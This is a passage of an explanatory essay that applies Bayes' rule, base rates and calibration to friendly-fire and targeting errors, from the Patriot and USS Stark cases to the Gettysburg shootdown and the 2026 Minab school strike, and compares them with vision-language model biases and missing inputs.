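A missile label is therefore right about 18 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because prior odds of 9 to 41,000 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 990 (0.99/0.001) give posterior odds of roughly 1 to 4.6. For nine in ten missile labels to be right, the criteria could mislabel only one flight in the whole war.

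The number of sorties only approximates the number of tracks. Several batteries may have tracked the same aircraft, and each could lose it and open a new track, so the Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. But many other flights never came near a battery. Errors also cluster, because aircraft that land at the same base fly similar paths. The false track of 2 April may not have come from an aircraft, in which case the number of nearby radars matters more than the number of flights.

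Reports from the field suggest that 18 percent may be too high. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a television reporter who travelled with Patriot crews and said that ghost missiles had appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. With 200 ghosts and nine real missiles, a missile label would be right about 4 percent of the time. The count is rough, since several batteries may have reported the same ghost. But by Hawley's count, crews fired in only 11 engagements, nine of them against real missiles, so almost all the false labels disappeared before anyone fired. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that the computers usually corrected themselves, and that a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, once burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

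The odds in the Tornado's case were even worse, because all nine missiles were ballistic. Aircraft usually carry anti-radiation missiles, and CBS News reported that no Iraqi aircraft were flying when the Tornado was lost. The chance that any given track was an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was close to zero, so even a very good rule would have been wrong most of the times it applied that label.

The same criteria would work well in a raid of 100 missiles and 100 aircraft, where they would correctly label 99 of the missiles and mislabel an average of 0.1 aircraft as missiles. The Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. No friendly jets fly that high, and the Army would have tolerated many mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot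 inherited the logic but operates in much more crowded airspace.

### When a doubtful label justifies firing

A label that is usually wrong can still be a good reason to fire. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *C*_wrong the cost of a wrongful shot and *C*_miss the cost of a missed threat. Rearranging the odds rule from the first section gives a threshold for *p*. Firing is cheaper when

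*p* > *C*_wrong / (*C*_wrong + *C*_miss).

If missing a real threat is as bad as a wrongful shot, firing is justified only when the probability that the threat is real is at least 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. A label that is right 18 percent of the time justifies firing only if a miss is at least 4.6 times as bad as a wrongful shot.

For a ballistic missile, it might well be. Commanders in 2003 worried about chemical warheads, which could have killed a great many people. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the radar and the people near it, a loss closer in scale to that of a jet and its crew. The smaller potential loss and the lower base rate were both reasons to set a much higher threshold for anti-radiation missiles than for ballistic missiles.

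The formula assumes that a shot always stops a real threat. If a shot works only with probability *s*, firing has less benefit, and *s* × *C*_miss replaces *C*_miss in the threshold. More seriously, the formula omits the option to wait. Waiting is worthwhile if a few more seconds of tracking could change the label and still leave time to fire. If the crew had waited briefly, the Tornado would probably have survived, but they thought a missile was heading for them and could not know how much time they had.

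The people who write the classification criteria and rules of engagement effectively choose the threshold for treating a contact as a threat months or years before an operator has a missile symbol on the screen and a minute to decide. They often don't state how much harm they expect from each kind of error.

### What a miss cost the USS *Stark*

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. An American radar plane had warned the ship about the Mirage more than an hour earlier.

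The U.S. Naval Institute's account of the attack helps explain why the crew were so relaxed. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. On that record, the chance that the next mission would include an attack on an American warship was probably below 1 percent, so the crew were right to think one unlikely.

They mistakenly treated a low probability of attack as a reason to do nothing. How likely an attack must be to justify a response depends on the response. An unnecessary radio warning does almost no harm, so even a 1 percent chance of attack justified one. The Mirage's radar locked on to the ship at 9:02 p.m. A minute later, a radar operator asked permission to send a warning, and Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge, said, "No, wait." The ship did not call the aircraft until 9:08, when the first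 missile was already in the air. When a Mirage had approached the destroyer USS *Coontz* three days earlier, the crew radioed it at 39 miles, turned the ship broadside to it and put a missile on the launcher, and the aircraft never turned towards them.

False alarms had also weakened the *Stark*'s defences. The operator of the equipment that detects incoming missiles had turned off its audible warning because, he later said, it sounded too easily and distracted him. An alarm with too many false positives can therefore lead operators to miss real threats.

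The Iraqi pilot was also following a classification rule. Iraq treated every ship inside a certain zone of the Gulf as hostile, and he believed the *Stark* was inside it. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that American tracking data put the ship 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone.

The Navy's own investigation found that the existing rules of engagement had been sufficient for the *Stark* to defend itself. A May 1987 report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past says President Reagan nevertheless told warships to "defend yourselves", while the admiral in the Gulf insisted that the rules had not changed. The revised rules that followed freed commanders from waiting for the first shot and also gave them "an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people", as Admiral Crowe put it in the U.S. Department of Defense report on the *Vincennes*. In September 1987,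 the US also reissued a notice warning that aircraft in the Gulf that failed to identify themselves could be at risk. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) recounts that after fighting with Iran in April 1988, Reagan let American ships fire on Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant vessels, though this change did not concern aircraft.

The risk to officers' careers also changed their incentives. The Navy reprimanded the *Stark*'s captain and Moncrief, and both were to leave the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Stars and Stripes (April 1988) quoted an unnamed admiral who considered reluctance to shoot a bigger problem than trigger-happy commanders.

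All this made failing to fire on a real attacker seem worse to a captain, so he would fire at a lower probability that an aircraft was hostile. It did not make any particular aircraft more likely to be hostile. Less than three months after the admiral's remark, the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655. The lower threshold probably contributed, but Rogers had also heard false reports that might have led a more cautious captain to fire.

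### A learned rule that is too broad

AI models can also learn classification rules that are much too broad. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, asked two vision-language models whether workers on construction sites were in danger from an excavator. Each of 355 pairs of images showed the same scene twice, once with the worker close to the machine and once with the worker well clear of it. When the worker was well clear, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called 74 percent of the scenes hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B called all of them hazardous.

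The models had not simply failed to see the distance. They usually gave the nearer worker the higher hazard score, in 79 percent of pairs for Qwen and 73 percent for InternVL, and Zhou could recover the distance fairly reliably from their internal activations. Zhou writes the score, which is the log-odds of answering "hazard" rather than "safe", as

*S* = *b* + Δ*r* + *ε*.

Here *r* is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if far, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, and *ε* is random variation. The offset *b* is the average score when the worker is far. The model answers "hazard" when *S* is above zero, so a large positive *b* causes false alarms even if the model registers the distance perfectly. When Zhou removed the worker from the picture, Qwen's hazard rate fell to 11 percent. The models had apparently learned to associate the presence of both a worker and an excavator with danger.

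In the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, evidence is added to a starting value, the log of the prior odds. The offset *b* works much like that starting value, except that nobody chose it. The RAF inquiry could identify Patriot's criteria as too broad, whereas Zhou needed hundreds of matched images to estimate the offset. The offset was also hard to remove, because raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more real hazards. Zhou did better by tying the decision to the model's internal estimate of distance. With this change, Qwen passed 58 percent of safe scenes, up from 36 percent, without missing more hazards.

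InternVL's alarm was no evidence of danger in these scenes, whatever the base rate. It went off in every scene where the worker was well clear, so its likelihood ratio could not be above 1. Both models are small by current standards, and the strongest current models may do much better.

### Confidence when the mix of cases changes

Patriot's symbol looked the same however weak the evidence was. A model that gives a probability can show how strong the evidence is if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the predictions given 80 percent confidence turn out to be right. Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. They group answers by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

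Good calibration on one set of cases does not guarantee it on another. *Prevalence shift*, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines it, is a change in how common each class is while the cases within each class look the same as before. If this is all that changes, there is an exact correction:

new odds = model's odds × (prior odds in the field / prior odds in training).

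Suppose a model was trained on images of which half showed threats, and it now classifies an object as a threat with 99 percent confidence. If only one object in 1,000 in the field is a threat, correcting for that base rate lowers the odds from 99:1 to 99:999, a probability of about 9 percent. This correction works only if the model was calibrated before it was applied, threats look as they did in training, and the base rate in the field is known, and none of these conditions is safe to assume in a new war.

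Some of what a model has learned can carry over to new data. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained a simple readout of the internal activations of video-language models to estimate whether a video had yet shown the evidence needed to answer a question. On benchmarks excluded from its training, the readout still tended to score videos that showed the evidence above those that did not. The models' confidence in their answers was a poorer guide in all seven models compared. But a good ranking does not determine where the threshold should be. If every score rose by the same amount on new data, the ranking would stay the same, but an alarm set at the old threshold would go off more often.

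Choosing the calibration method that performs best in the laboratory may not help much. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compares seven calibration methods on eight medical vision-language models. For most of the models tested on retinal images, a method's ranking on familiar data had little or no relation to its ranking on data from elsewhere, and sometimes the order tended to reverse. The cameras and clinics differed as well as the patient mix, so prevalence shift was only part of the problem.

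A model's own predictions can provide an estimate of the new mix of classes. Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, tested this with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Their method uses CLIP's more confident predictions on unlabelled images to estimate how common each class is, then corrects its answers accordingly. Together with an adjustment for the new images' general appearance, this raised average accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points.

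Rare threats would be a harder case. The criteria in the Patriot example produce about 50 missile labels in 41,000 flights, so counting labels would overestimate how common missiles were by a factor of more than five. Weighting the labels by confidence would help only if the false ones had lower confidence than the true ones.

### Why a balanced test misleads

Developers often test a classifier on roughly equal numbers of threats and harmless cases, because real threats are scarce and a realistic test would contain hardly any. The share of alarms that are right, which researchers call precision, depends heavily on this choice. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the formula:

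precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

Here *p* is the base rate, TPR is the share of threats that set off the alarm, and FPR is the share of harmless cases that do. As *p* shrinks, false alarms come to outnumber correct ones, even though the classifier has not changed.

Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report a medical competition that measured this effect. Programs from 11 teams looked for early cancer in images of the oesophagus. They were specialised image classifiers, not vision-language models, but the same arithmetic applies to both. The organisers scored them at a realistic ratio of 100 harmless images to each cancerous one. Several programs separated the two kinds of image well overall, but for most of them only a small share of alarms were correct. By the formula, a program that caught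 90 percent of the cancers and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless images would be right in about 8 percent of its alarms at that ratio, compared with 90 percent on a balanced test.

Balanced tests also tend to contain too few harmless cases to reveal a small false-alarm rate. Suppose a model correctly classifies all 500 threats and all 500 harmless aircraft in a test. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on the harmless aircraft, so the test cannot confidently rule out that rate. Over 41,000 flights, that rate would produce about 246 false alarms against nine real missiles, and fewer than 4 percent of alarms would be correct. To show with about 95 percent confidence that the model would average no more than one false alarm in 41,000 flights, testers would need about 123,000 harmless cases without an error.

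## Missing and degraded inputs

A false-alarm rate measured in a test holds only while the equipment works as well as it did then. In combat, receivers fail, data links drop out and radars stop covering part of the sky. Whoever is judging a track then has less evidence than usual and may not know it.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second because its crew mistook both jets for cruise missiles. The *Gettysburg* is the same class as the *Vincennes* and also uses Aegis. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out.

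### Two jets that looked like missiles

The *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the ships around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. On the evening of 21 December, the group carried out its first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Marine Corps Times reports that the change surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

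His ship had operated with the carrier on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strikes. The watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return, according to passages of the investigation in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

By 11:25 p.m. GMT (already 22 December in the Red Sea), observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but at least three Super Hornets were still in the air. Two were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the team concluded they were anti-ship missiles. The first was a jet fitted out as a tanker. Its two crew members saw the ship launch a missile and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. Within about a minute the ship fired at a second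 jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, and the missile passed about 30 metres behind it. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

By then, at least one screen showed the correct identity. At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, long after the second missile had missed.

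### Four sources of evidence, all impaired

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a defence news article that quotes the investigation at length, is the fullest public account of the equipment. Several watchstanders told investigators that the ship's IFF failed often and in several ways, which would not all have misled a crew in the same direction. When the display failed to show Mode 5, the encrypted mode, a jet that had answered correctly would have looked silent. When it showed stale replies, a newly arrived attacker could have looked friendly. At other times, the replies did not correlate with the network that combines ships' radar measurements into shared tracks. This is an association fault, in which a reply reaches the ship but is not matched to the track it belongs to.

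Link 16, the tactical data link, should have provided a second way to identify friendly aircraft, which use it to broadcast their position and identity. It had been unreliable for weeks. On the night of the incident, it went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots, so the outage cannot be the whole explanation. Investigators also listed a problem with the position reports themselves among the ship's deficiencies.

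Radar was weaker than usual too. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar to land its helicopter, and coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the engagements. A gap in coverage can break the record that shows an aircraft came from a friendly carrier. An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane flying overhead might have filled the gap, but it had trouble with its radar.

The operators had just changed shift and, according to The Washington Times (2025), did not know that the IFF system had malfunctioned. This made the malfunction more dangerous, because the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Others on board knew that the system failed often, but nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

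The IFF fault on the *Gettysburg* also affected other ships. A Navy officer told reporters that the underlying software problem, in how IFF worked with other systems, existed "across the board" and that contractors were still correcting it. Since the incident, the Navy had spent more than $55 million on deficiencies in Aegis, including other faults. A fault shared by many ships is harder for any one crew to recognise, because a crew that compares notes with other ships may find the same symptoms there and take them for normal.

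Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but does not mention equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article gives the IFF malfunction as one reason the jets appeared as unknown. The investigation's own wording is better evidence. It names the deficient IFF and Link 16 reports among the circumstances, and faults the captain because he had "the ability to have understood and mitigated both" these and the crew's lack of proficiency.

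That criticism seems fair but incomplete. Investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. But a captain can hardly allow for a fault that his own watch team doesn't know about. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame and wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk accumulated in the group.

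### How much silence proves

The value of a missing IFF reply depends on how often friends fail to give one. Suppose that enemies never give a valid reply and that, with the equipment in good order, 2 percent of friendly aircraft fail to. The likelihood ratio for silence is then

1 / 0.02 = 50.

If a fault raises the share of friendly aircraft that are silent to 30 percent, the ratio falls to 1/0.30, or about 3. If the receiver is dead, every aircraft appears silent, so the ratio is 1 and silence is no evidence. The operator sees the same track without a reply in all these cases.

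For example, suppose one in ten of the unidentified tracks near the carrier is hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 9.

| Condition of the IFF system | Share of friends that are silent | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 50 | 85% |
| 10% chance that it is faulty | 4.8% | 21 | 70% |
| Known to be faulty | 30% | 3.3 | 27% |
| Dead | 100% | 1 | 10% |

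All the numbers are invented, but the rows differ enough to change what a captain should do. At 85 percent, firing leads to less expected harm even if a wrongful shot is five times as bad as a missed attacker. At 27 percent, firing leads to less expected harm only if a missed attacker is at least 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful shot.

The second row applies when nobody is sure whether the system is working. If *w* is the probability of a fault, the share of friends that are silent is

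0.02 × (1 − *w*) + 0.30 × *w*,

which comes to 4.8 percent when *w* is 0.1. A mere one-in-ten suspicion of a fault therefore removes more than half of silence's weight as evidence. This happens because silence from a friend is so rare in a working system that even an unlikely fault would account for most of it. A crew does not need to have diagnosed a fault to discount silence, only to have a reasonable doubt about the equipment.

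Software could estimate *w* continuously by querying aircraft whose identity is already certain. The *Gettysburg* had at least two nearby that night, its own helicopter and the Hawkeye. Suppose a ship queries five known friends and exactly two do not answer. The chance of this is about 0.4 percent if the system is working and 31 percent if it is faulty, so the result is 82 times more probable under a fault. That raises a 10 percent probability of a fault to about 90 percent, and the likelihood ratio of silence drops below 4. The calculation assumes that each aircraft fails to reply independently of the others. A check also goes out of date quickly when faults are intermittent.

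A fusion system that stores a single figure for silence, calculated when the equipment was new, will use 50 when the right figure is 3. A person who has not heard about the fault makes the same error. The Tornado's failed transponder in 2003 silenced only one aircraft, whereas a fault in a ship's own receiving or display equipment can make every friend in range appear silent, so the ship's crew is more likely to notice the pattern.

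Knowing about the IFF fault might still not have been enough to change the crew's minds on the *Gettysburg*. If they were 99 percent sure that all friendly aircraft had landed and that anything else in the air was an attacker, their prior odds were 99 to 1 in favour of a threat, and it hardly matters whether silence multiplies those odds by 50 or by 3. A valid reply could have changed their minds. If enemies never give one, a single reply outweighs any prior short of certainty. The IFF failure therefore did more harm by removing the one piece of evidence strong enough to correct the crew's mistaken belief than by adding a misleading silence.

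### Unexplained losses in 2026

Friendly fire has since destroyed at least three more American fighters, and probably a fourth, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The public evidence does not yet support treating these losses as further cases of failed identification equipment.

On the morning of 2 March, three F-15Es went down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the region, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation. Many people took this to mean a ground-based missile battery. Two days later the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had hit all three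 jets with three missiles. The accounts may be compatible, because a country's air defences include fighters.

TWZ (2026) could not confirm the newspaper's report but found it consistent with the damage visible in a video of one aircraft. In June, *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) still called the report uncorroborated. That article covered an interview on Iranian state television in which three pilots said that their low-level raid on an American base in Kuwait had confused the defenders into shooting at their allies. The pilots had an obvious motive to claim this, but Central Command had itself mentioned Iranian aircraft, so a Kuwaiti pilot could reasonably have expected to meet some that morning.

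If the F/A-18 account is right, a missing IFF reply would explain only part of the incident. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF. Wrong codes or a malfunction could have left the F-15Es unidentified, but standard Western procedure then calls for the pilot to identify the aircraft by eye. A video that appeared a few days after the shootdowns seems to show that the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to do so. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, Newdick (2026) considered the video probably genuine, though unverified, and quoted a former F/A-18 pilot who could imagine one accidental launch but not three. The former pilot suggested that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, but found even that barely plausible.

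The number of aircraft helps narrow down the cause of any IFF failure. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) raises the question of whether all three jets failed to reply or the fault lay on the receiving side. If each F-15E had an independent 2 percent chance of failing to reply, all three would do so once in 125,000 times. A fault in the interrogating aircraft, or a wrong code that all three shared, would be a far more likely explanation. This assumes that someone queried them, which nobody has confirmed. The magazine uses the incident to warn about AI weapons but offers no evidence that an AI model played any part in it.

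There was still no public explanation by the autumn. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but does not say what caused it.

In the most recent case, an F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December. i24NEWS's *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (2026) reports that a semi-official Iranian news agency credited Iran's air defences, while Iran's military blamed American fire. Two days later, Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at ships in the area. The pilot was rescued in good condition.

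*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced the same day that it would use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new phrase does not explain what caused the error. An unnamed official confirmed to Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, but *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether anything had hit it. As of 6 December the full investigation was continuing, and Central Command had not said whether the other aircraft's crew had misread a sensor, lacked an input or attached a correct identification to the wrong track.

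### A model with an input missing

An engineered fusion system can keep a separate record of whether each input is working. A multimodal model has no such record unless someone supplies one, and its internal arithmetic tends to cover the gap. A vision-language model's attention weights always add up to 1, so if a photograph fails to arrive, the weights on the remaining tokens grow. In the first layer, the weight that token *i* gives to each remaining token *j* becomes

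*a*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *A*ᵢ),

where *A*ᵢ is the total weight that the photograph's tokens would have received. If that total was 0.6, every word of the accompanying report now counts two and a half times as much. The model then produces an answer in the usual way.

Developers can train a model to report that it cannot see a picture. This is easiest when the input is missing, because the sequence contains no image tokens. A black frame from a dead camera is harder, because it produces a full set of tokens that the model has to recognise as empty. Noise or blur that hides only the object in question is harder still, because the rest of the picture looks normal. The *Gettysburg*'s faults varied in a similar way. A blank IFF screen might have prompted questions, but the new watch had little reason to question a screen that showed some replies and omitted others.

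Testers can measure the problem by keeping the question and removing, blanking or corrupting the picture. Accuracy alone does not show whether the model detected the change. Suppose a model picks the right answer from four options 70 percent of the time with the pictures and 50 percent without them. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model must be getting many answers from the wording of the questions and its general knowledge, which is partly a defect of the questions. To find out whether the model detected that the pictures were missing, testers have to offer "cannot tell" as an answer, count how often the model chooses it, and check whether its stated confidence falls along with its accuracy. The result also depends on the wording of the question and the kind of damage, so a model that rarely gives unsupported answers when pictures are missing may still give them often when pictures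 are blurred.

The readout that Ben-Ami and colleagues built for video models gives some reason to think that models detect missing evidence better than their answers suggest. They studied evidence that had not appeared yet, and a broken sensor may affect a model differently. Still, a similar readout could warn an operator when little evidence supports an answer.

The usual way to make a model more robust is to train it with inputs missing. In modality dropout, the training program hides the picture in a random share *q* of the examples so that the network learns to make the best use of the text alone. If this works, losing an input lowers accuracy gradually instead of causing a collapse, and the model's confidence falls to what the remaining evidence justifies.

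For identification, though, randomly hiding inputs during training leads a model to ignore silence even when it is evidence of a threat. The program hides an input equally often for threats and for harmless objects, so in the training data the likelihood ratio of a missing input is *q*/*q* = 1. A model that learns this will correctly ignore missing IFF replies when the receiver is dead, but it will also ignore them when the receiver is working and silence should multiply the odds of a threat by 50. Training on records from real operations has the opposite weakness. If the equipment worked well during those operations, the model will learn to treat silence as strong evidence and will keep doing so after a fault.

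The model can get both cases right only if its input distinguishes them. "The aircraft did not answer" and "the ship was unable to ask" need different entries, but many data formats would record both as the same blank field. The training examples also have to include both kinds, with the right proportion of threats in each. Testing takes more work too, because there are 14 ways to lose some but not all of four inputs, before counting partial faults, and good performance with one input missing does not guarantee good performance with two missing.

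A status entry can be wrong, just as the new watch on the *Gettysburg* was wrong about IFF. Just as a crew can check IFF by querying known friends, an operator can test the model's inputs by regularly sending it a picture with known contents, through the same camera link and software as the real ones, and checking its description. This would expose a dead or frozen channel within one cycle of checks, but not a smear on the lens that covers the one vehicle that matters.

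## Outdated records against current evidence

An input can also arrive intact but be years out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. Staff had just heard about the war and were calling parents to collect their children. The missiles probably hit their intended target. American planners had a record that listed the building as part of a naval base, but it had been a school for about a decade.

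A warship may have only minutes to identify an aircraft, whereas a building doesn't move, so a record of its use can remain correct for decades. Rechecking that record usually turns up nothing new. Planners still have to combine sources, in this case an old label, satellite images and whatever analysts had written about the site since then.

Counts of the dead differ. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, puts the total between 157 and 168, including 123 to 125 children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165, and Iranian officials spoke in March of at least 175. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* quotes Iranian state media's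 figure of 168 children and 14 adults, which is probably a mistake, since 168 was the earlier total for everyone killed.

### A label that nobody changed

Two weeks after the strike, The New York Times (2026) described the preliminary findings of a military inquiry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, had sent US Central Command information on the building with a code that marked it as a military target. Officers there used this outdated information to create the strike coordinates. By then, the record had not matched the site for years.

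| Period | The site | The target records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Military site |
| 2013–2016 | A fence goes up between the building and the base | No change |
| 2018 | Satellite images show painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | No change |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes the change, but in a separate tool |
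| February 2026 | Classes are in session | Still a military target |

The newspaper's review of satellite images also found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and three public entrances had opened. But according to AP (2026), the school still lay inside the same walled compound as the base, so a reviewer who expected to see a base could easily have mistaken the school for part of it.

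The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says that people reviewed the building several times but no one updated the database, and that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the playground markings had been visible for at least a year. The planners may have only needed to examine those pictures more closely.

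The analyst who did notice the change in 2019 recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The DIA is supposed to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Target data were outdated well beyond Minab, and in the mid-2010s the data for Syria were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

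This was a failure of association, as on the *Vincennes*, but here a correct observation about a building was never linked to its target record.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of Cohen's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

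If much of the data on Iran was old, the alerts would have appeared on a large share of all targets, which would help explain what happened but not excuse it. Suppose every wrongly labelled building carried an alert, but so did 60 percent of the correctly labelled ones. The likelihood ratio of an alert would then be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is little help in deciding which building to check first. The operator on the *Stark* who silenced his missile alarm had a similar complaint. But an alert about old data means the label is weaker evidence than it looks, so the sensible response was to get better evidence, starting with targets close to civilian buildings.

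Other safeguards should have worked even without the alerts. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Commanders can also request "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it here. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

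The Pentagon had meanwhile cut its teams responsible for looking for civilians by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. The cuts also stopped work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. A former official told AP that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there, so the cuts did not create that problem, but they removed a chance to catch the error.

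In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and thought the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were "spread thin".

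### How much an old label is worth

A label loses value as evidence with age, at a rate that depends on how often buildings change use. If a fraction *h* of military buildings pass to civilian use each year, the chance that a label is still right after *t* years without a check is

(1 − *h*)ᵗ.

With *h* at 0.5 percent and *t* at 13 years, this comes to 94 percent, so in a list of 1,000 such buildings about 63 would now be civilian.

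Suppose a picture of the building shows playground markings and its own public entrance, a combination found at 80 percent of schools but only 0.5 percent of naval buildings. The likelihood ratio is then 160 in favour of a school. If we assume for simplicity that any building no longer in military use has become a school, the old label implies odds of about 1 to 15 that this building is a school. The picture raises those odds to about 11 to 1, a probability of 91 percent.

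Someone who treats the label as if an analyst had confirmed it last week would get a very different result. If a fresh label has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the same picture raises the probability of a school to only 1.6 percent. Even that would justify another look, given how many people may be inside a school. All these numbers are invented, but they show why it is essential for a database to include the date of each label.

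### The dispute over AI's part

Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, which *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes as an AI-powered program for data fusion and decision support. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and many people suspected that AI had chosen the school.

Officials soon disputed this, telling The New York Times in March that investigators had considered AI models and other software as possible causes, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which probably reflected ordinary human error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports a similar account from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They thought the base had probably been on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades.

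Bloomberg's September investigation cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review who, according to Erfan's summary, named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes well beyond what the officials said, because they named overreliance on AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has published no such conclusion.

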